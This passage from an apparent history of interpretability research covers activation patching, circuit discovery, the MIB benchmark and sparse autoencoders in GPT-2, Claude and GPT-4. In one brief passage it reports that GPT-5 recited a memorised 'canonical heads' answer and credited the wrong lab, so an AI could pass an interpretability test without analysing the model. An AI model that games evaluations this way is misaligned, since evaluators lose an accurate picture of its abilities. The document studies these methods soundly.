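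Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, asked whether a model follows a particular algorithm. Someone who is dancing is moving, but "not" reverses the inference, so someone who is not moving is not dancing. A simple program can solve such problems by storing the relation between the two words and flipping it if the sentence contains "not". Geiger and colleagues looked for where BERT might store that relation. Linear probes did little to narrow the search because they found the relation at nearly all of the 36 locations tested, even with Hewitt and Liang's control for memorisation.

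They therefore swapped activations between pairs of examples and checked whether BERT's answer changed exactly as the program's would. At the most promising location in BERT, they did this for every pair in their dataset of 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps in all. The largest group of examples in which every swap matched the program had 98 members. Even a group of 20 would almost never arise by chance, so the match was real, but it covered less than 4 percent of the data. The search was not exhaustive, so larger groups may exist.

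### Facts and indirect objects

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model stores facts. They called their version of patching causal tracing. They added random noise to the numbers that represent a sentence's subject, rather than replacing the subject with another one. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last word fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the blocks of neurons had an effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

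Meng and colleagues concluded that blocks of neurons in the middle layers store facts, and they tested this by editing one. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table. An activation k that represents the subject goes in, and Wk comes out, carrying what the model associates with that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they searched for an output v that produces "Paris" and then changed W so that k leads to v. In its simplest form, the change is

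W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, and inputs at right angles to k give the same result as before. The full method also adjusts for the inputs that the block usually receives. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME installed the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Ordinary retraining of one layer succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence for the theory of storage. ROME's results on a harder dataset were stronger evidence, because its edits carried over to reworded prompts without spreading to other subjects, while rival methods tended to fail at one or the other.

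The other influential paper of 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), analysed how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to somebody, so the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's influence on chosen later components without changing its influence through other routes. They identified 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and Name Movers copy the remaining name to the output.

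Wang and colleagues tested the circuit more thoroughly than many later users did. They replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages from sentences that used the same templates but three unrelated names. The circuit's average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, keeping 87 percent of the effect. But a smaller circuit, without the heads that oppose the right answer or act as backups, came within 0.1, so the less complete explanation was better by faithfulness alone.

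They therefore tested the circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. Random removals gave similar results in both. When they searched for the removals that made the two differ most, the difference reached 3.09, almost as much as the original effect. The circuit also leaves out the blocks of neurons, which stayed intact in every experiment although the model can't do the task without them.

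The best evidence for the circuit is a successful prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should lead to more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of sentences in which the model assigned the wrong name a higher probability from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

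### Automated search and gradient shortcuts

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated part of it with a program called ACDC. The program starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components, replacing each one's signal with its corrupted value. If the output barely changes, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, and each one needs its own run, so the search is slow even on a small model.

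Nanda proposed a faster approximation called attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient of the output score m with respect to the activation a:

effect ≈ (a in the clean run − a in the corrupted run) × ∂m/∂a

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the score changes linearly with each activation, and the estimate can be badly wrong when it doesn't. An example is the function used earlier to explain integrated gradients, m = 1 − max(0, 1 − a), with a corrupted activation of 0 and a clean one of 2. Patching in the clean activation raises m from 0 to 1, so the real effect is 1. The gradient at 0 is 1 and the activation changes by 2, so attribution patching predicts an effect of 2.

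The remedy is also the same as it was for saliency maps. Averaging the gradient along the path from 0 to 2 gives ½, and 2 × ½ = 1. Researchers therefore returned to integrated gradients, this time to find circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used five steps along the path, which takes more compute than a single gradient but far less than patching every connection.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

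Less than a year after the ROME paper, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested its assumption that edits should work best where tracing shows a fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a given layer and how well ROME could change the fact by editing that layer.

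At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME could change them by editing layer 6.

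ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so tracing may have added little because there were few failures to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the layer explained much less of the variation in editing success, 58.5 percent on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

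The experiment doesn't show that tracing finds the wrong place. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. On this view, tracing finds where the information is during a run, which is a different question from where to intervene. The result does undermine the common practice of confirming an explanation by editing the component it identifies, because a successful edit is weak evidence if edits elsewhere also succeed.

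Some researchers kept choosing layers by tracing. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) reports editing the fifth layer based on tracing results, and *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes the same procedure in a two-layer toy model. Two papers can't show how common the practice was. It may also have done little harm, because ROME works at most layers.

### Noise, swapped names and the choice of score

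Zhang and Nanda carried out the first systematic study of the method's settings. They began by comparing two ways to corrupt the prompt. Meng and colleagues had added noise to the subject, while Wang and colleagues had swapped names. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts to test both on GPT-2 XL. With noise, restoring the middle layers had a clear peak effect around layer 16, as in the ROME paper. The peak was between a half and a fifth as high when they swapped subjects instead, and no longer stood out.

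In experiments on the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda found that the Name Movers normally direct 58 percent of their attention to the right name. Noise split their attention between the two names, 26 to 21 percent, which doesn't happen in ordinary sentences. Restoring the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only half of it after noise. Noise therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism itself as well as hiding the name. Deleting pixels from photographs had caused a similar problem in tests of saliency maps.

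The choice of score mattered too. Meng and colleagues had measured the probability of the right answer and found that the last word fragment of the subject's name was decisive. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at that position by the total effect at the middle of the name:

| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
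| Swapped it for another | 4.33 | 1.22 |

A ratio below 1 means the middle of the name mattered more than the end. So when noise was used, changing the score was enough to reverse the conclusion.

Probability, unlike logits, cannot fall below zero, so it also hides components that work against the right answer. After a name swap, the right name had an average probability of only 3 percent, so patching could lower it by at most three points on average. As a result, the probability metric missed one of the two heads known to work against the right answer.

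Results also depended heavily on which names were corrupted and how many layers were restored at once. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching found at most one of the three Name Movers, but when they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers at once. Doing so produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers separately, so a sharp peak may exaggerate how much any one layer does.

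Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping words rather than adding noise where possible, measuring the logit difference, trying several choices of word to corrupt, and patching single layers first. None of this adds much computation. They did not conclude that results obtained with noise were false. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise. Their indirect-object experiments also used Wang and colleagues' circuit as the reference, although patching had helped to find that circuit.

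### Backup heads and dormant directions

Researchers who patch or delete part of a network assume that the rest carries on as before. Wang and colleagues had already seen this assumption fail. When they removed all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over copying the name. Had they only removed heads, they would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly mattered.

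Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had encouraged backup components to form. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation between layers in a language model trained without dropout, which they called the Hydra effect, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. If deleting a component has little effect, the component may be unimportant, or something else may have replaced it. Researchers have to measure what the later layers do to tell which is true.

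Patches that copy only one direction in activation space, instead of a whole activation, have a different problem. They appeal to researchers because a feature may correspond to a direction, and software can search for the direction whose patch has the largest effect. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that this search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

For example, a small network might have one input x, three activations a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and the output 2b + c. The network relies only on c, because a varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and b is connected but never varies. In the clean run, x is 4 and the output is 4. In the corrupted run, both are 0. Suppose we patch only the direction (1, 1, 0). The clean activations (4, 0, 4) have a component of (2, 2, 0) in that direction, so the patched activations are (2, 2, 0) and the output is 2 × 2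 + 0 = 4, the same as in the clean run.

The patch restores the whole effect without changing c, by using the variation in a to activate b, which is normally inactive. A larger patch that copies all of a and b gives (4, 0, 0) and an output of 0, which exposes the mistake. Makelov and colleagues reported such directions in real models, on both the indirect-object task and factual recall. They argued that the same effect could explain why ROME can change a fact in layers where tracing doesn't find it.

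Zhengxuan Wu, who had led the work on pyvene, and several colleagues argued in a published reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered explanations most people would consider good. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The reply doesn't remove the problem in the tiny network, which follows from arithmetic, but the two sides disagree about how often the problem misleads anyone in practice. Until that is clearer, comparing a direction with the whole component is an easy precaution.

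### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers alter the rest of the model during the test. They can set the other components to zero, to an average, or to their values on another prompt, and they can alter whole components or single connections. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that seemingly minor differences in these choices changed the scores a great deal. The choice of comparison prompt also helps define the task. For example, if the circuit is meant to choose "Mary" over "John" but the comparison prompt contains a random third name, the circuit only has to favor "Mary" over that name, which is easier.

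Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single correct circuit exists. In networks small enough to check every candidate, they found several different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly. The usual criteria gave no basis for choosing one as the real explanation.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the freedom to choose how to search for a circuit matters to someone who needs a single answer. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a circuit could be part of that documentation. Mahale varied seven choices in the search for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, including the search method, the type of corruption, the score and the size threshold, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then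 turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the computation was spread.

Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 percent) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28.5 percent) attributed it to late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4 percent of their connections. Using the same score throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4 percent, and no other single choice made as much difference.

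The headline figure exaggerates the problem because it comes from comparing circuits of 10 connections with circuits of 10,000, which would be described differently anyway. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the descriptions, 27.1 percent of pairs still differed on which layers were responsible, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but two competent analysts would contradict each other in more than a quarter of cases.

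The study is also limited to one model and one task. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and one of the four scores accounts for 52 percent of those that did. Every published option gets equal weight, although an experienced researcher would avoid some of them. The study is better evidence of how much freedom the software allows than of how often published circuits are wrong.

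### What the MIB benchmark changed

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, appeared in April 2025 and removed much of this freedom. It fixes the tasks, the models and the comparison prompt for every example, and it keeps some test data private. A submitted circuit C gets the faithfulness score

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component corrupted. This is the patching formula from the Eiffel Tower example, applied to a circuit. If the whole model scores 3, the fully corrupted one −1 and the circuit 2, then f = 3/4.

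Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted to find the components that help the model succeed, while others wanted to find everything that affects the answer, including heads that make it less likely. MIB has a separate measure for each goal. Both measures combine results from circuits of many sizes, so nobody can raise a score by choosing a convenient size.

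The benchmark also includes a network trained to solve the indirect-object task using a known circuit, so researchers can check each method against a correct answer, which interpretability usually lacks. The first two columns of results below show the average distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, where 0 is best. The last column shows how well each method ranked the known circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing.

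| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Exact patching and its approximations look equally good on GPT-2 small, but exact patching is far worse on Qwen-2.5, and on the known circuit it does worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow. They add that patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together, though the gradient methods share that weakness. A researcher who tested only on GPT-2 small, the field's usual model, would have missed the difference.

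MIB changed some practices more than others. Mueller and colleagues adopted the logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, so that guide influenced the standard. But Wang and colleagues had already used the score in 2022, and swapping words goes back to Vig and colleagues, so on these points the guide and the benchmark mostly codified what careful researchers already did. Comparing search methods across several models and a known circuit was a larger change. But MIB can't be used to evaluate patching itself, because it scores every circuit by patching. For the same reason, Mueller and colleagues expected higher scores for methods that corrupt activations in the same way as the benchmark, and the results matched that expectation.

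Uptake of MIB was modest at first. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB that attracted four teams with ten methods. Combining several search methods improved the results, as did ignoring connections whose effect changed sign between samples, but the winner depended on the measure. In the part about locating concepts, the best entries searched with nonlinear functions. Arad and colleagues warn that such functions may be able to find a concept that isn't in the model, and ask for more controls. Language researchers had faced the same problem with nonlinear probes in 2019.

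Patching doesn't look locked in, because no other method does the same job without intervening on the model, and researchers developed faster approximations when exact patching became too slow. The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small is a better candidate for lock-in. The MIB benchmark kept the task because so many people had studied it, and added two others that had received little study. GPT-2 small answered only 6 percent of the new multiple-choice questions correctly, so it was no use for studying them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still gives comparison with earlier work as one reason for choosing the indirect-object task and GPT-2 small.

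That reason is sound for a single paper, but the circuit is now too well known to suit every kind of test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's "canonical heads" and credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood. An AI system may score well on this task by repeating the published answer, without analysing the model.

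## 2020–2024: Dictionary learning grows from a hypothesis into a programme at three laboratories

Activation patching can show that a component matters, but a researcher first has to choose which components to test. Single neurons are often a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated things. Dictionary learning is meant to find better units automatically. It grew out of a hypothesis about why some neurons respond to unrelated things. Researchers at OpenAI described the hypothesis in 2020, and a team at Anthropic demonstrated it in tiny networks in 2022. By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all applied dictionary learning to large language models, but none had a reliable way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one.

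### Cats, cars and superposition

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the circuits series, describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly excite the neuron, and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in them rather than a shape that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons like this one make a circuit hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

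Olah and colleagues also found a clue to how a single neuron comes to respond to unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car neuron. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. This was one example from one network, and they described their broader claims about features as speculative.

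The problem is worse in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 briefly describe each of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. The descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, less than 2 percent of the total.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a network can store more features than it has neurons at all. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of numbers x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

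h = Wx  
x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each number in x stood for one feature, and the researchers controlled how often it was present. The smallest case stores two features in one number. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, h is x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the features as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the output is (1, 0). If only the second is present, h is −1 and the output is (0, 1). If both are present, h is 0 and the output is (0, 0), so the network recovers neither. If each feature independently appears in 10 percent of inputs, both appear together in only 1 percent, so storing them in one number causes errors in 1 percent of inputs, compared with 10 percent if the network ignored one feature.

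When a network was trained to store five features using only two numbers, and all five features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the step that replaces negative results with zero never stored more features than they had numbers to store them in.

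The experiments showed that superposition can happen, but only in very small networks trained on synthetic data. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks, and they were least confident that the neat geometry would. They had some indirect evidence that other results might generalise. Rarer features led to more polysemantic neurons in their toy networks, and InceptionV1 has more such neurons in its later layers, which detect rarer features.

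However, polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because they can form without it. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and reported that individual neurons could still have several meanings. Their explanation uses a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the network predicts that feature's word perfectly but must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always guesses between two words, for a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The neuron's output is then identical for both features, so no analysis of that neuron could separate them. Critics challenged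 the evidence for superposition again in 2026.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features because it might reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for, or help show that a model will never deliberately deceive people. They saw three ways to get one: train models without superposition, recover the features from an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. The Anthropic team gave up on the first approach because of the experiments with one active neuron.

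Recovering features afterwards is a form of sparse coding, an older technique that represents each data point as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In 1996 Olshausen and Field proposed learning the dictionary from the data, and the idea became influential in image processing. Yun and colleagues applied it to a language model in 2021, the year before the toy-model paper. In 2022 Lee Sharkey and two colleagues responded to that paper with an interim report on the AI Alignment Forum, in which they tried a simple version of sparse coding called a sparse autoencoder.

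A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients f, most of which should be zero. The decoder uses the coefficients to build an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = max(0, E(x − c) + b)  
x̂ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and these directions are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of the weights and constants to minimise

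‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the coefficients, with a strength λ that researchers set. They usually keep every direction at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions allows many descriptions of the same activation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, ½√3) and (−½, −½√3). The activation (2, 0) is twice the first direction, so its coefficients can be (2, 0, 0). The three directions add up to zero, so adding 1 to every coefficient gives (3, 1, 1) without changing the reconstruction. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours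 the first, which uses a single feature.

In this example, the encoder can compute that description in one step. If the rows of E are the same three directions and the constants are zero, multiplying E by (2, 0) gives (2, −1, −1), and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives (2, 0, 0).

The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, which makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If λ is 0.4 and the correct coefficient is 2, using 2 gives a penalty of 0.8 and no squared error. Using 1.8 gives a penalty of 0.72 and a squared error of 0.04, for a lower total of 0.76.

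The example also assumes the three directions are known. On a real model, training has to find the directions and the coefficients together, and nobody knows how many directions there should be.

### Ratings for features and neurons

Two groups published results within weeks of each other in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) came from researchers outside the big laboratories, at organisations including MATS and Apollo Research. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

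To score a feature, they gave a language model text that activated the feature, had it write a description, and then had it use that description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. On average, dictionary features scored higher than neurons, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers. Independent component analysis did about as well by layer 4, and the autoencoder offered almost no improvement in the final layer.

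The scores were modest in absolute terms too. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The fifth feature's label, "legal terms and court case references", was plausible but predicted its activity poorly. Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that the scoring method might be at fault in later layers, where a feature may be easier to recognise by its effect on the output than by the text that activates it.

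They also used activation patching on the indirect-object task. Replacing a few dictionary features shifted the model's predictions towards those for a different name, and fewer replacements were needed than with principal components. This test matters because the autoencoder's training does not use the model's output.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much smaller model in far more detail. Their transformer had one layer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096.

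One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the word fragments that activate the feature, and 98 percent of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron is equivalent to the feature, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers held the feature at its maximum, a model that had been counting from 1 to 10 switched to Arabic script. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, which a linear probe for Arabic could not have shown by itself.

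They chose that feature because it was easy to check, so they needed another way to assess typical ones. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored strong and weak activations separately, 412 ranges in all, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning to someone who sees only the examples that activate it most. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

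A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one very small model and one rater, who was also an author. An automated test also favoured features, by a narrower margin. Given a description of a feature or neuron, Anthropic's model Claude had to say which words that feature or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

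Bricken and colleagues included a random-network control in their first paper, which the inventors of the early saliency methods had not done. They shuffled the model's weights and trained another dictionary on the result. Many of its features each responded to a single word fragment, and they could make little sense of the others. They concluded that the richer features in the original dictionary came from what the model had learned. But they judged the shuffled network by eye, invited readers to do the same, and reported no scores that others could compare.

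Changing the size of the dictionary also changed the features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Dictionary learning found the third without anyone thinking to look for it. This is an advantage over a probe, which can find only what its user specifies. However, the number of features depended on a setting the researchers had chosen. They conjectured that an ideal set of features exists and that small dictionaries summarise it, but they couldn't check this.

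### Scaling to Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the paper that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". The paper was more cautious. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and found none satisfactory. They also said the question they could least answer was how much of the layer their features explained. A bigger dictionary doesn't solve these scientific problems. But the announcement described a clear task that a well-funded laboratory could carry out.

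The interpretability team at Google DeepMind took up dictionary learning in early 2024. In a progress update modelled on Anthropic's monthly ones, the team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing basic research on the autoencoders themselves. The team tested Anthropic's suggestions before adopting them. One was a way to revive dead features, which stop responding to anything during training. It did worse than the existing remedy until the team modified it, and even then they saw no compelling reason to switch.

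In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each word fragment. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to photographs of it, although the dictionaries had been trained only on text. Claude 3 Opus rated about a thousand passages that activated this feature, and rated those with the strongest activations as highly consistent with its label. The team had picked the feature because its meaning was straightforward, so the result shows that clear features exist in a large model but not how common they are.

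Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and security flaws in code, which explain much of the interest from safety researchers. The team warned against drawing strong conclusions from these features, because a model can contain a representation of lying without being deceptive itself.

The share of dead features also rose with dictionary size, from about 2 percent in the smallest dictionary to 65 percent in the largest, where only roughly 12 million features ever responded.

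In June, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead features to 7 percent. They replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. This removes shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so the compute required would keep rising as models grew.

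| Work | Model | Largest dictionary | Reported quality of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 131,072 | Recovers 94.5% of the layer's contribution to prediction |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 34 million | Explains at least 65% of the variance in activations |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | Predicts as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |

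The dictionaries grew more than a hundredfold in under a year. The last column doesn't show whether they improved, because each team reported its result with a different measure.

### Free dictionaries

Other researchers quickly joined in. By the time Gao and colleagues published, at least three groups had released autoencoders for small open models, and Marks and colleagues had used the features to build circuits. Joseph Bloom, the former maintainer of TransformerLens, made one of these releases, which covered every layer of GPT-2 small. He also started SAELens, a free library for training autoencoders and loading those trained by others. The website Neuronpedia displays features alongside the text that activates them, so visitors can explore a dictionary without writing code. OpenAI released its own code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, which again made that model the easiest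 to start with.

These tools didn't help much with larger models, because training good dictionaries for them took much more compute than fitting a linear probe. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained dictionaries itself and released them for free. The main release contains more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million features in total. It covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The full set has more than 2,000 autoencoders, including versions with different numbers of active features.

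The project used over a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations. Few university groups could have afforded that, but anyone could now download the dictionaries under a licence that allows free reuse, or try a demonstration on Neuronpedia. The paper appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop, so the method was also reaching the longer-established community of language researchers.

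Gemma Scope was the kind of subsidy that matters early in Arthur's model of adoption. It removed the largest cost of using sparse autoencoders and made Gemma 2 attractive to study, whether or not the model suited the research question. None of this amounts to lock-in, because in 2023 there was little evidence of a better method, and researchers began serious comparisons with simpler methods only in 2024.

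### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

As researchers developed more versions of the autoencoder, they settled on two quantities for ranking them. Sparsity is the average number of features active at once, called L0. Reconstruction is how closely the decoder's output matches the original activation, or how well the language model still predicts text when that output replaces the activation. Allowing more active features makes reconstruction easier, so researchers train autoencoders at several levels of sparsity and plot reconstruction against sparsity. A new design counts as an improvement if its reconstructions are better at the same sparsity.

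Google DeepMind's gated autoencoder did well by this measure, needing about half as many active features as the standard design to reach similar reconstruction. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used one part of the encoder to select the active features and another to set their strength. Only the first part incurs the penalty, which avoids shrinkage. Gao and colleagues then reported that TopK had the best overall results of the designs they compared. In July 2024, *Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, reported better reconstruction than the gated and TopK designs with JumpReLU, which sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for each feature. Gemma Scope used JumpReLU.

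Reconstruction and sparsity are attractive targets because software can calculate both on any model, without human raters or knowledge of the model's true features. Good reconstruction is also useful, because a dictionary that loses half of an activation can't fully explain what the model does with it. The drawback is similar to the one Koch and Peterson described for AI benchmarks. Researchers could keep improving the trade-off between the two measures without measuring the quality they cared about.

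A useless dictionary can score almost perfectly on sparsity and reconstruction. In two dimensions, one could draw 360 directions, one per degree of the circle. Any activation would lie within half a degree of one of them, so a single coefficient would reconstruct it with an error of less than 1 percent of its length. Yet a researcher would learn nothing about the model from these directions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, that an infinitely large dictionary can reconstruct every activation using one feature at a time.

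Real dictionaries are far from that extreme, but the curve was still a poor guide to how well people could understand their features. The gated-autoencoder team had raters, all of them authors or colleagues, judge whether 342 features from the old and new designs were interpretable, mostly without knowing which design each came from. A "no" counted as 0, a "maybe" as 1 and a "yes" as 2. The new design, which had half as many active features, scored 0.13 higher on average, a difference too small to rule out chance (p = 0.06).

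The measure of reconstruction could also flatter a dictionary. A common version, called loss recovered, compares the autoencoder with deleting the activations altogether:

(loss after deletion − loss with the autoencoder) / (loss after deletion − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 12 if a researcher deletes the activations, and is 2.2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 9.8 of the 10 points of added loss, so it scores 98 percent. Deletion does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 percent, but replacing GPT-4's activations with its reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute comparison, which shows much more clearly how much of the model's ability the features fail to capture.

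Relying on average error is a particular problem for safety research. Elhage and colleagues reckoned that language models store information about people whose names appear less than once in a million word fragments. A dictionary could leave out a feature that rare with hardly any change in its average error, and a feature for some unusual kind of deception might be just as rare.

Gao and colleagues tried several other measures, which sometimes gave conflicting results. Allowing more active features made it easier to find one that matched a known property, such as the language of a text, and gave each feature a narrower effect on the model's output. But it also made features harder to describe with simple word patterns. Automated descriptions could score well even when they were too broad. For a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", an explanation that covered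 every use of "stop" still received a high score.

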